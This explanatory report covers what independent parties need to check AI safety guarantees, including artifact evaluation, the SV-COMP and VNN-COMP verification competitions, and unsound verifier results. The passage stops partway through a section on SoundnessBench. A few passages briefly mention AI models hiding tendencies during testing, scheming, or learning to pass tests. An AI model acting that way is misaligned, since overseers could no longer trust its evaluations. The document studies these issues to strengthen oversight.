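# What independent parties need in order to check a published AI safety guarantee

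## What a safety guarantee says and what it means to check one

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a published claim that a named system has a stated safety property under stated conditions. Some guarantees rest on a mathematical proof, for instance that small changes to an image never alter a neural network's answer. Others rest on measurement, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused in a test. Developers publish guarantees when they release a model, and researchers publish them in papers. Regulators, customers and other researchers rely on them, often without access to the model, data or code behind the claim. An artifact is a model, dataset, piece of code or similar item that a checker needs in addition to the text of the publication.

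Most guarantees have the form "system S meets specification P under assumptions A." The specification states exactly what the system must do and for which inputs. The assumptions are what must be true of the world for the guarantee to hold in actual use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches to building AI systems with such guarantees. It makes the assumptions a separate component, a "world model" that describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. The proof holds relative to that model, so if the model leaves out something important, the system can still do harm even though the proof is valid.

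Suppose a company sells a small neural network that reads handwritten digits on medical prescriptions. It publishes the claim that, for each of 100 listed images, changing the brightness of any number of pixels by up to 0.02 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, never changes the digit the network outputs.

### Claims about every input and claims about a sample

The company's claim is formal, which means it covers every image within the limits, including images nobody has looked at. The network gives each digit d a score s(x, d) on image x. If one of the listed images shows a 7, the claim for that image is that s(x, 7) is greater than s(x, d) for every other digit d and every x whose pixels are all within 0.02 of the original's. Nobody can check this by trying every such x, because a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and moving each one only up or down by the full 0.02 would already give 2^784 images,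 or about 10^236.

A verifier avoids this problem by reasoning about the whole set of permitted inputs at once. It is a program that tries either to prove that a system meets its specification or to find an input for which the system violates it. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) define the task as a search for a permitted input and the network's output for it, where the output has the property under examination, here a wrong digit. If no such pair exists, the claim holds. If the verifier finds one, the input is a counterexample, an image within the limits that the network misreads. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the claim unresolved. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include a time limit in the definition of a verification problem, alongside the network and the specification.

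A verifier's proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. Ordinary bugs can make a verifier unsound, and so can rounding errors. Isac and colleagues point out that many verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which computers round to a limited number of digits, and that the resulting errors can lead a verifier to report a false claim as proved.

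Suppose instead that the company had skipped the proof, tested the network on 10,000 altered images drawn at random from within the same limits, and found that it read all of them correctly. The company's claim about the network would then be empirical. If the true share of misread images were r, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws would be (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% once r exceeds roughly 3/n. The company could therefore say with 95% confidence that the network misreads fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images, but not that it misreads none. The estimate also wouldn't apply to images chosen by a forger who wants a dose misread, because the forger wouldn't pick them at random.

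That calculation covers only the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets two further conditions for inferring behaviour in use from test results. The test inputs have to resemble the real ones, and a pass has to reflect an underlying property of the system, not that it has learned to pass the test. Random pixel noise doesn't closely resemble smudged ink, so the digit reader's test would probably fail the first condition however many images the company sampled.

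The formal claim has gaps too, since it does not cover a 101st image or a digit written at a slant. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses formal methods, notes that verification gives certainty for all cases within a mathematical model, but that the guarantee is only as good as the model.

Most published guarantees about large language models are of the measured kind. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the typical example of a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set. They argue that an outsider needs the prompts, the procedure for judging the answers, the scoring rubric and the identity of the model version to evaluate that number. They also distinguish the number from the conclusion developers often draw from it, that the model is safe enough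 to release. An outsider who confirms the 94% may still have no reason to accept that conclusion.

### Seven things a checker needs

For the digit reader, as for most guarantees, what an outsider needs comes to seven items.

| Item | What it is | For the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact thing that the claim is about | The file of weights for version 1.2, whatever version the company sells today |
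| Specification | What the system must do, and for which inputs | The 100 images, the limit of 0.02, and the rule that the reported digit stays the same |
| Evidence | The record on which the claim rests | The verifier's log, with its verdict on each image |
| Tool and its version | The program that produced the evidence | Release 3.1 of the verifier, with its settings |
| Environment | The hardware and software around the tool | The graphics card, the numerical library, and a limit of ten minutes per image |
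| Assumptions | What has to hold for the claim to matter in use | Pharmacy scanners never shift a pixel's brightness by more than 0.02 |
| Means | Permission, instructions and computing power | A licence to run the weights, a guide to the scripts, and up to 17 hours of computing |

Even the items that look like paperwork are needed. TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing software systems, advises authors to archive the exact version they used in a form that can't be changed, because readers have to work with the same material. Instructions matter as much. Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023) report in *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023* that they had the tools, test problems and scripts from a software verification contest, and could even use the organiser's own computers, but still had to ask the organiser how to run everything.

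It is easy to misidentify the system that a language model's safety guarantee covers. Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from different moments in training, and the product customers use adds filters and monitoring to one of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want authors to state which checkpoint they tested, whether they had made it less likely to refuse requests for the test, whether they tested offline or in live use, and which surrounding components were running.

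An outsider's level of access to the system also determines what they can attempt. Black-box access only lets a checker send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) places a range of "grey-box" arrangements between the two, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. It uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to the code, documents, data and internal findings that surround a model, which covers much of the rest of the table. A verifier works on the weights, so someone with black-box access to the digit reader could refute the company's claim by finding a counterexample but could never prove it.

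### Three ways to check

The obvious check is for an outsider to re-run the verification with the company's weights, images, verifier and settings on similar hardware, and see whether the same 100 verdicts come out. For this, the outsider needs the system, the specification, the tool, the environment and the means, plus the original log for comparison. A re-run can catch invented results, copying errors, and results that depended on luck or on one particular machine.

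A re-run also repeats the original's mistakes. Suppose the company's script stored brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and the verifier applied the limit of 0.02 on that scale. The verifier would then have proved the network safe against changes 255 times smaller than the published ones. Every re-run would return the same 100 verdicts, which would be correct for the smaller changes but would not show that the network is safe against the published ones. Nor would a re-run test the assumptions about pharmacy scanners.

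A certificate records why a result holds, so a simpler program, called a proof checker, can check the result without repeating the search. For a violation, the counterexample is enough, because running the image through the network shows which digit it returns. When verifiers disagree at VNN-COMP, the organisers (Kaulen and colleagues) accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the specification. Certifying that no counterexample exists is harder because the certificate has to account for every permitted image. Isac and colleagues count only a handful of neural network verifiers that can produce such a certificate.

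When a certificate does exist, the outsider no longer has to trust the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) bases its method on this idea, allowing an untrusted solver as long as the certificates are small and a machine can check them. The outsider needs the system, the specification, the certificate and a trustworthy proof checker, but not the original tool or most of its environment. However, a certificate covers only the problem as the verifier encoded it, so the error over brightness scales could go undetected here as well. Isac and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own tool, whose proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns a network and its specification into equations. Measured results have no certificate in this sense. An outsider can recount a log of 10,000 correct answers, but the log cannot establish that the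 company sampled the images fairly or that this network gave the answers.

An outsider can also test the system without using the company's method, by running a different verifier, writing new scripts or deliberately attacking the network. The outsider needs access to the system (black-box access may be enough), the specification, the assumptions and permission, but not the original tool, log or environment. A fresh test has a good chance of exposing the brightness error because it does not reuse the script that caused it.

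An outsider's new result can be hard to interpret. If the outsider scans digits written on grey paper and the network fails, the company's claim still stands because the pixels have changed by far more than 0.02, though a pharmacist might reasonably find the claim less useful. Results are harder to interpret for measured claims. One valid counterexample refutes a formal claim, no matter who finds it or how, but a refusal rate of 88% where the developer reported 94% may only mean that the outsider used other prompts or a stricter judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research that found measurement choices often explain the differences between published success rates for attacks on language models.

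### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, defines terms for some of these checks. Researchers repeat a result when they run their own experiment again on the same system. In ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, and replicated when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM previously used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them to match other sciences but did not change the badges on older papers, so "replicated" on a 2019 paper means what "reproduced" means now.

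An outsider who successfully re-ran the digit reader's proof would reproduce the result. A fresh test would replicate it only if it measured the same thing, and many fresh tests do not. Neither term fits certificate checking well, because the checker confirms the result without obtaining it again. ETAPS, a group of software conferences that awards badges on the ACM model, allows small numerical differences if a paper's main claims still hold. It also warns that its ordinary artifact review cannot earn a paper the "replicated" badge, because the reviewers work with what the authors gave them. A reader who takes a badge for a second, independent finding may therefore overestimate the evidence.

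### Why outsiders, and why safety in particular

Independent checks are good practice for any result, but there is reason to think safety claims need them more. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from what a claimant has to show. A demonstration is enough to establish that a network can read digits, but a safety claim says that a system will not do a certain thing, even when somebody pushes it to. The support for such a claim is a search that found nothing, and that search is weaker if the people who ran it hoped to find nothing than if they hoped to find a failure. The paper therefore asks for at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim.

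Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a plainer reason in *Frontier AI Auditing*: the company judging whether a model is too risky to release is also competing to release it. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that governments and buyers act on developers' safety claims. By their assessment, standard results in image recognition come with code, weights and a fixed test set, whereas a developer's conclusion about systemic risk comes with almost nothing an outsider could re-run. They call this an "evidential inversion" because the more consequential claim comes with less evidence that outsiders can check.

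Independent checks seem to be rare, but the evidence is limited. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A new paper also can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. The study is therefore decent evidence that outside checks seldom happen before publication, but it reveals little about how often they happen later.

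Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a model which hides a tendency during testing leaves the same record as a model without it. An outsider who can only query the model can't tell the two apart any better than the developer can. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

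Some artifacts, however, should not be public. A set of prompts that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons could help somebody build one. Weights are trade secrets, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a qualified independent party must be able to examine the material, which does not require publishing it. They say that authors who cannot allow even a confidential review should narrow their claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that developers acknowledge what they withhold, describe its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. Everybody else then has to rely on those reviewers, so Vishwarupe and colleagues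 would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years.

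## Re-running software verification: conference artifacts and the SV-COMP competition

Researchers in software verification, the field that builds programs to prove things about other programs, seldom have much reason for secrecy, so they can usually share their tools, test programs and logs. Since 2011, volunteers at their conferences have been testing this material. The field therefore gives some idea of how outside checks go when confidentiality is not an obstacle. On the evidence so far, most attempts to re-run published software research still fail, though one large competition has done much better.

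### What an artifact committee checks

After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can usually send their artifacts to an artifact evaluation committee. Its members download the material, follow the instructions and decide which badges the paper may carry on its first page. In *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations*, Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) trace the practice to a software engineering conference in 2011. By 2020, about 90% of the eligible papers at PLDI, a programming languages conference, came with artifacts.

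ACM's scheme has five badges. "Available" means that the artifact is in a permanent public archive. "Functional" means that the committee found it documented, consistent with the paper, complete and runnable, and "Reusable" sets a higher bar for the same qualities. The "Reproduced" and "Replicated" badges concern the paper's results. Readers can easily overrate the Available badge, because nobody has to run anything to award it. The 2026 SPLASH programming conference warns authors and readers that an artifact can be Available after failing its evaluation, or without being evaluated at all.

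Permanent storage still matters. TACAS asks each paper to cite the exact version of its artifact by a permanent identifier called a DOI. Where a DOI is impossible, it suggests a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file is altered. It recommends archives such as Zenodo and does not accept code-hosting sites, because their owners can close them, as happened to Google Code. Winter and colleagues found that 23% of artifact links to institutional websites were broken, compared with 1% of DOI and similar links. Among papers that had passed evaluation, they found a working link for 675 of the 683 that also carried the Available badge, but for only 431 of the 602 without it. Later readers therefore could not easily obtain more than a quarter of the approved artifacts in the second group.

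Independent parties may also lack permission to use an artifact. Only half of a sample of 100 evaluated artifacts contained a licence file, although Winter and colleagues found a licence for another 22 on the download page.

TACAS publishes a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer stored as a file, so that reviewers don't have to recreate the authors' setup. The 2026 version comes with Ubuntu 25.04 and common programming languages installed. FM, a conference on formal methods, discourages virtual machines in the same year because they are hard to support across reviewers' computers, some of which have Intel-type processors and others Apple ones. It prefers Docker images, which package a program with its libraries but don't simulate a whole computer.

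*Artifact Evaluation*, the guidelines for the computer-aided verification conference CAV, shows how much help authors get. CAV assigns at least two reviewers to each artifact. They spend the first six days on a "smoke test", which checks only whether the artifact starts. The authors then have five days to fix any problems. In the full review, which lasts about two weeks, reviewers compare the output with the paper's claims and can keep asking the authors questions. If the experiments take days or weeks, CAV asks for a representative subset that runs in about eight hours on a laptop.

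Many results need such a subset. *Reproduction Package for TACAS 2026 Article 'A Case Study in Firmware Verification'* (2026) contains all the materials for a study of Intel firmware, including guides and processing scripts. The full evaluation took 1,751 hours of processor time on its creators' cluster. On a two-core computer, the stated minimum, it would take more than a month.

CAV also makes allowances for parts that authors cannot share. They may leave out confidential cases, or replace live calls to a language model with a stored file of the model's replies. Using stored replies is sensible, but a reviewer can then check only how the authors processed the replies, not whether the model would give them again.

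In 2026 CAV made artifact submission voluntary for every category of paper, though it encourages authors to submit. The outcome of the evaluation has no effect on acceptance. If a CAV paper has no badge, a reader can't tell whether the artifact failed or the authors never submitted one.

### A hundred packages from ICSE

Committees review artifacts in the weeks around publication, while the authors are available. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (Muttakin, Mondal and Roy, 2026) tested what outsiders can do with artifacts later. The study started with 1,372 research papers published between 2015 and 2024 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Only 796 had a working link to an artifact containing something to run. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 from those, spread across the years.

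Two of the researchers, each with more than a decade of experience as a developer, spent about 650 hours on the sample. When the first could not get a package to run, the second tried independently. This changed the outcome for one of 37 packages. Forty packages ran to completion, 13 of them without modification. Another 24 ran in part, and 36 did not run at all.

Only 14 of the 40 programs that ran gave the paper's original results. Another 12 gave different results, and two gave none. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining 12 matched, because nothing explained how the output related to the paper. Given the sample size, the true share of such packages that a skilled stranger can reproduce is probably between 8% and 22%.

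These failures don't show that the other papers were wrong. The two researchers generally stopped if four hours of troubleshooting got them nowhere and the documentation was poor, and they lacked the hardware that some packages needed, such as a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. Somebody with more time, or with help from the authors, would have done better. But a regulator or customer checking a claim is likely to be in much the same position as the researchers, and probably less skilled. Recent packages were not clearly better, since 8 of the 11 from 2021 ran fully but only 7 of the 22 from 2024 did.

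Of the 60 packages that failed wholly or in part, 55 had problems with the computing environment. Forty-seven did not specify the operating system or hardware, 33 did not list the required libraries, and 30 did not give version numbers. Poor instructions affected 42 of the 60. One package needed five hours of debugging because a command lacked the option that gives a program access to the graphics card, and the only symptom was a message about division by zero. Another listed more than 100 Python libraries, some of which existed only on the author's computer.

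Packages with none of the three environment problems ran 78.8% of the time, compared with 8% for packages with all three. Packages ran 85.7% of the time when their documentation covered the purpose, the system, the installation, the commands and how to verify the output. Some of that difference must come from the authors, since people who write careful instructions probably also write careful code. Containers such as Docker images also helped. About two-thirds of packages with containers ran, compared with 31% of packages with source code alone. But when a container failed, the researchers often could not see inside it to repair it.

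### Why badges did not prevent this

One ICSE 2023 paper carried both the Available and Reusable badges. In May 2024 a user who tried its artifact reported that the program kept failing to open a file and sometimes crashed with a memory error. Muttakin and colleagues suspect missing files or an undocumented assumption about the environment.

Computer security offers better evidence than that one anecdote. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to run the artifacts of four conferences, two of which had committees that awarded badges to artifacts. Among artifacts with the "Results Reproduced" badge, the strongest those committees awarded, 24% did not run. Among those with the Functional badge, 36% did not run. These are not precise failure rates, because the first is based on only 22 badges and the team normally limited debugging to an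 hour per artifact. They do show that an artifact with a badge may still not work for the next person who tries it.

Some of the reasons are outside a committee's control. Some authors had shown reviewers data that they never released, sometimes to protect people's privacy, and some experiments needed particular radios or phones. Other artifacts had changed since the review. The libraries and online services that a program calls also keep changing after its paper receives a permanent badge. The review can also be at fault. One paper had all three badges, but its online artifact produced only supplementary figures, not the ones behind its main claims.

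How a committee works seems to matter more than whether a conference has one. At ACSAC, reviewers and authors exchange fixes for a month, and artifacts that went through this process were between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that did not. At WiSec, where the committee tries the artifact and reports the outcome, Olszewski and colleagues detected no such difference. Authors decide whether to submit, so part of ACSAC's advantage may come from who took part.

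### How SV-COMP scores a proof

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2012. It is an older counterpart of VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers. Every team must submit its tool in a form that the organisers can run, and a team whose tool fails to run scores nothing.

A verification task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. Suppose a program sets x to 0, adds 2 until x is at least 100, and then calls an error function if x is odd. The property is that the program never calls the error function. The expected answer is "True", meaning that the property holds. If x started at 1, the answer would be "False", because x would end at 101.

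A bare "True" gives an outsider very little to check, so SV-COMP asks for a witness wherever its formats allow one. For "True", the verifier supplies a correctness witness, which typically contains invariants, statements that hold each time the program reaches a certain point. In the example, "x is even and at most 100" would be a sufficient invariant. Without running the loop to the end, a second program, called a validator, can confirm that this invariant holds at the start, that one more pass through the loop preserves it, and that it rules out the error. For "False", the verifier supplies a violation witness, which describes an execution that breaks the property. The validator then confirms the witness, refutes it or stops without a verdict.

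Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, set out the scoring:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| "True", correct, with the witness confirmed where one is required | +2 |
| "True", but the program violates the property (a wrong proof) | −32 |
| "False", correct, with the witness confirmed | +1 |
| "False", but the property holds (a false alarm) | −16 |

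A correct answer scores no points if no validator confirms its required witness. One wrong proof cancels the points from 16 correct proofs, so an unsure tool does better to give no answer. For either verdict, answering raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is more than 94% likely to be right.

The penalties discourage unsound tools but do not eliminate them. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in 2026, solved 16,550 tasks and gave three wrong proofs. A newcomer, iekke, took third place in the category for concurrent programs despite 22 wrong proofs, because it also got 2,473 tasks right.

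### The re-run of the 2023 competition

Gerhold and Hartmanns wanted to find out whether outsiders could reproduce the 2023 SV-COMP results. Running that full edition once took 490,858 runs and 1,114 days of processor time, or about eight days on the organiser's cluster of 168 machines. They had no comparable cluster, and the competition's scripts were closely tailored to the organiser's, so they asked the organiser for access and re-ran a subset there.

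They chose the subset by hand, looking for places where the ranking was most likely to break. They took tools with nearly equal scores, a tool that had won one category and gone badly negative in another, and a tool that combines several algorithms and might therefore behave differently from one run to the next. These are the scores that moved, along with UGemCutter, which sat between two of them:

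| Category | Tool | Published score | Re-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | UAutomizer | 2,725 | 2,733 |
| Concurrency | UGemCutter | 2,714 | 2,714 |
| Concurrency | UTaipan | 2,607 | 2,613 |
| Java | JBMC | 669 | 667 |
| Java | MLB | 495 | 496 |
| Overflows | VeriFuzz | −87 | −80 |

A tool called LF-checker also showed small differences. Every score matched exactly for two other tools, Symbiotic and Deagle, and the ranking held throughout. Most of the differences arose because a result counts only if it arrives within 900 seconds, so a tool that needs 899 seconds one day and 901 the next gains or loses the points for that task. Gerhold and Hartmanns still warned the organiser about close rankings, because UAutomizer's eight extra points nearly equalled its 11-point lead over UGemCutter.

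Gerhold and Hartmanns could not reproduce one result, the one that won VeriFuzz the gold medal in the program termination category. In their re-run, VeriFuzz had the same number of correct "True" verdicts as before but no correct "False" verdicts. They suspected a bug in the scripts or a mistake of their own, and were still investigating when they published. Their conclusion that the competition's main results are reproducible is reasonable for the rankings they checked, but it does not cover this one.

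The organiser's instructions, sent on request, were incomplete at first. They omitted some required Python libraries and explained only how to run one sub-category at a time. They also left out the step that validates witnesses, because the organiser had assumed nobody would want to repeat it. Without that step, the tables did not separate confirmed answers from unconfirmed ones, and the scores came out significantly different. An outsider who could not write to the organiser might well have announced that SV-COMP was not reproducible.

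### How independent was it?

The people who reproduced the results were independent, but the organiser supplied nearly everything they used: the tools, tasks, scripts, machines and instructions. ACM's definition of "reproduced" allows this. Gerhold and Hartmanns argue that their own fumbling added some assurance that the scores were genuine, because they used the scripts in ways nobody had planned for, which would probably have exposed scripts that merely faked a competition.

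Like any re-run, though, this one would have repeated faults in the shared material, such as a task with the wrong expected answer. SV-COMP relies on its competitors to catch such errors, a safeguard that ordinary artifact evaluations lack. The tasks are public, the teams inspect the results before publication, and any team can challenge a task. A team that has lost 32 points because of a wrong label has a strong incentive to challenge it.

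Gerhold and Hartmanns concede that their choice of subset could have missed an erratic tool that won a medal by chance, and they suggest that a random sample would support a statistical guarantee. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs all matched the published results, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of all the runs would differ. At the 2023 average, the sample would take about seven days of processor time, which one desktop computer with several cores could complete over a weekend, though somebody would first have to adapt the scripts to run outside the cluster. The sample would not establish which of two tools 11 points apart should rank higher.

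### What the 2026 edition publishes

SV-COMP has since grown far too large for an outsider to repeat in full. The 2026 edition evaluated 74 verifiers and 20 validators. Running the verifiers once took more than a million runs and nine years of processor time, about three times as much as in 2023. Validating the witnesses took another eight years of processor time.

The organisers have made the parts easier to obtain, though. Beyer and Strejček list eight permanent archives, each with its own DOI, containing the tasks, the results, the tools, the witnesses, the description of the witness format and the software that ran the competition. They also list the public repository and exact version of each major component, including release 3.34 of BenchExec, the program that measures and limits time and memory. The processing scripts are also public.

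Beyer's *Find, Use, and Conserve Tools for Formal Methods* describes a shared catalogue with one structured entry per tool. The entry for UAutomizer's 2024 version gives the program's DOI, the command-line option to use, the only extra package it needs (a version of Java) and a container image in which it runs without further installation. Many ICSE packages failed because they lacked these details. Beyer concludes that such an entry makes it possible to run the tool at any time and reproduce the competition's results. That may be too optimistic, because the container images are on Docker's and GitLab's servers, and TACAS rejects company-run code repositories as archives since the company may stop the service.

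To enter SV-COMP, a tool must be available for anybody to download, under a licence that lets anybody evaluate it and publish what they find. The licence may not restrict the use of the tool's output, such as logs and witnesses. The test programs come with broader rights. People may study, change, run and redistribute them, and even make money from them, so that developers of commercial verifiers are not excluded. These rules prevent a problem that documentation cannot fix, where an outsider has the software but may not say in public that it failed.

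### Checking the witness instead

An outsider without nine years of processor time can check witnesses instead. The validation part of the 2026 competition covered 229,118 of them, all generated by verifiers for C programs, and the organisers have archived the competition's witnesses for anyone to download. The validator Goblint handled 52,863 correctness witnesses in 36 hours of processor time, or about two and a half seconds each, and the organisers recorded no errors among its verdicts.

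Some witnesses take more work to check. Until 2025 a validator had 15 minutes for a correctness witness, the same time a verifier has to solve the task from scratch. A witness that takes that long to validate saves no work. For 2026 the organisers cut the limit to five minutes, hoping that verifiers will produce witnesses that are substantially easier to check than the original problem is to solve. The limit for violation witnesses is 90 seconds.

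Many correct answers still go unconfirmed. In the largest category, which tests whether a program can reach an error, ESBMC-kind came second with 7,273 solved tasks. It also gave the right answer on another 2,456 but received no credit for them because no validator confirmed the witness. The organisers know those answers are right, but someone with only the witness and the available validators would not.

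Validators are also more complex than proof checkers, which are supposed to be small and simple. CPAchecker and UAutomizer, two of the most successful validators, are full verifiers that also compete under the same names. The scoring rule requires confirmation by a validator, but that validator can come from the same team as the verifier. If a verifier interprets part of the C language incorrectly, its team's validator may well make the same error. This is a real possibility, because Beyer and Strejček describe a clear formal definition of meaning as "painfully missing" for C and Java. They have begun to include tasks in SV-LIB, a new format that has such a definition.

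Among the validators, UAutomizer wrongly confirmed 11 of the roughly 74,000 correctness witnesses it decided, and CPAchecker wrongly refuted 16. These counts are uncertain because, when nobody knows in advance whether a witness is valid, the organisers decide by a vote in which at least two validators must reach a verdict and at least 75% of them must agree. An error that most validators share would therefore count as the correct answer. The competition also includes 135 handwritten witnesses whose correct verdict is known, but that is a small number to test validators on.

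Outsiders cannot check proofs of several important properties because there is no supported format for the correctness witness. In other cases, the organisers run validators only on a trial basis, and the results do not affect the score.

| What the verifier claims to have proved | Can a validator check it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| A C program never reaches a given error | Yes, but not in the categories for arrays, floating-point numbers and heap memory; on trial for concurrent programs |
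| Its signed integers never overflow | Yes; on trial for concurrent programs |
| It always terminates | On trial |
| It uses memory safely | No |
| It frees all its memory before it ends | No |
| It has no data races (conflicting simultaneous accesses to memory) | No |
| A Java program's assertions always hold | On trial |
| A Java program never throws a runtime exception | No |

Floating-point arithmetic is also what most neural networks run on, and researchers have developed separate proof certificates for those.

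When no witness is available, SV-COMP awards the two points for "True" if the verdict matches the expected answer. This only works for programs whose correct answer is already known. Symbiotic won the memory-safety category in 2026 with 3,834 solved tasks and two wrong proofs, which the organisers caught by checking the expected answers. A company that ran Symbiotic on its own code would have no expected answers and no witness for a validator to check, so its best option would be to run a different verifier and see whether the two agreed.

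## Disagreeing verifiers: the VNN-COMP neural network competition

Researchers who build verifiers for neural networks also test them by running several on the same problem and comparing the answers. Their annual competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. Every tool gets the same networks and properties, and the organisers publish the results. The comparison has exposed many wrong answers. But unsound proofs have also received full marks, because a tool can report a proof without showing it to anyone.

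### What the verifiers receive

An instance, the organisers' term for a single problem, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network comes as a file in ONNX, a common format that stores the network's layers and weights so that different programs can run it. The property is written in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs.

A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample that the verifier has to look for. Take the digit reader from the first section and an image of a 7 whose first pixel has a brightness of 0.50. The file would contain lines like these:

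```
(assert (and (<= 0.48 X0) (<= X0 0.52)))
...
(assert (or (<= Y7 Y0) (<= Y7 Y1) ... (<= Y7 Y9)))
```

X0 to X783 stand for the pixels and Y0 to Y9 for the scores of the ten digits. The last line requires some other digit to score at least as high as the digit 7. If no input satisfies every line, the property holds.

Related instances form a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. The smallest networks have about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. All are much smaller than a modern language model.

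### Points, penalties and the burden of proof

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proved the property or found a violation. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores zero for no answer. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right, which is almost exactly the threshold at SV-COMP.

The organisers then convert each tool's points on a benchmark into a percentage of the best tool's points. A negative total becomes zero, which weakens the penalty for wrong answers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) records 35 wrong answers by the verifier NeuralSAT on a traffic-sign benchmark. Its 5,250 negative points became a score of 0%, the same score as a tool that was not run on the benchmark.

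For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so the organisers need a way to decide which answers to penalise. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the property. The organisers run that input through the network themselves, using a standard program called ONNX Runtime, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the input does break the property, every tool that answered "proved" loses 150 points.

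This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but only a "violated" answer comes with evidence, in the form of an input that anyone can test. If no competitor finds a counterexample to a "proved" answer, the organisers award the ten points whether or not the proof was right. In the main track of the 2026 edition, 1,982 of the 3,164 instances the winning tool solved (63%) were "proved" answers.

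Some of these answers aren't meant as proofs. SobolBox, which entered in 2025 and 2026, samples inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and can return "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The verifier NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. These answers are closer to what the first section calls measured claims, but the published totals count all "proved" answers the same way.

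### Marabou's 200 proofs

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier has won every edition since, proposed a benchmark of 200 instances on two small vision transformers. These are image networks with the same basic architecture as a language model. The property to verify was that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 never changes the classification. To keep the benchmark hard, the team removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, along with those for which the property was easy to prove.

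α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the 200 within the time limit. Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported all 200 as proved. Nobody had a counterexample, so Marabou received 100% for the benchmark and α,β-CROWN 39.5%.

After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's results were unsound. Marabou calculated rough bounds on the network's outputs and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no input satisfied the constraints, on problems where counterexamples were expected, and Marabou treated that result as a proof.

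Brix and colleagues added a note to the results but did not change the ranking, which put Marabou second with 594.1 points and PyRAT third with 585.5. Without its 100 points from this benchmark, Marabou would have come fourth. The following year's report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), repeated the explanation, including the statement that the Marabou team was looking into the problem.

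The 200 properties may still all be true. α,β-CROWN had proved 79 of them by another method, and the other 121 became unresolved again. The filtering made the error harder to catch because it removed the instances on which a rival could most easily have found a counterexample. In its description of the benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team now warns that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

### Hiding counterexamples on purpose

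Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on α,β-CROWN, dealt with this in *SoundnessBench* by building networks they knew to be faulty. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs, randomly assigned each input one of two labels, and fixed a region around it within which the label was supposed to stay the same. In ten of the regions, they chose a point near the edge for the network to misclassify. They chose no such point in the other ten, so that developers could not assume that every region contained an error.

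They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. It had to misclassify the ten planted points, but only by a small margin, because a larger one would have made them easier to find, and it had to classify everything else in the regions correctly. To meet the second goal, they attacked the network throughout training and trained it to classify each successful attack correctly. Correcting one weak spot tended to reopen earlier ones, so they kept training on attacks from the 300 most recent rounds.

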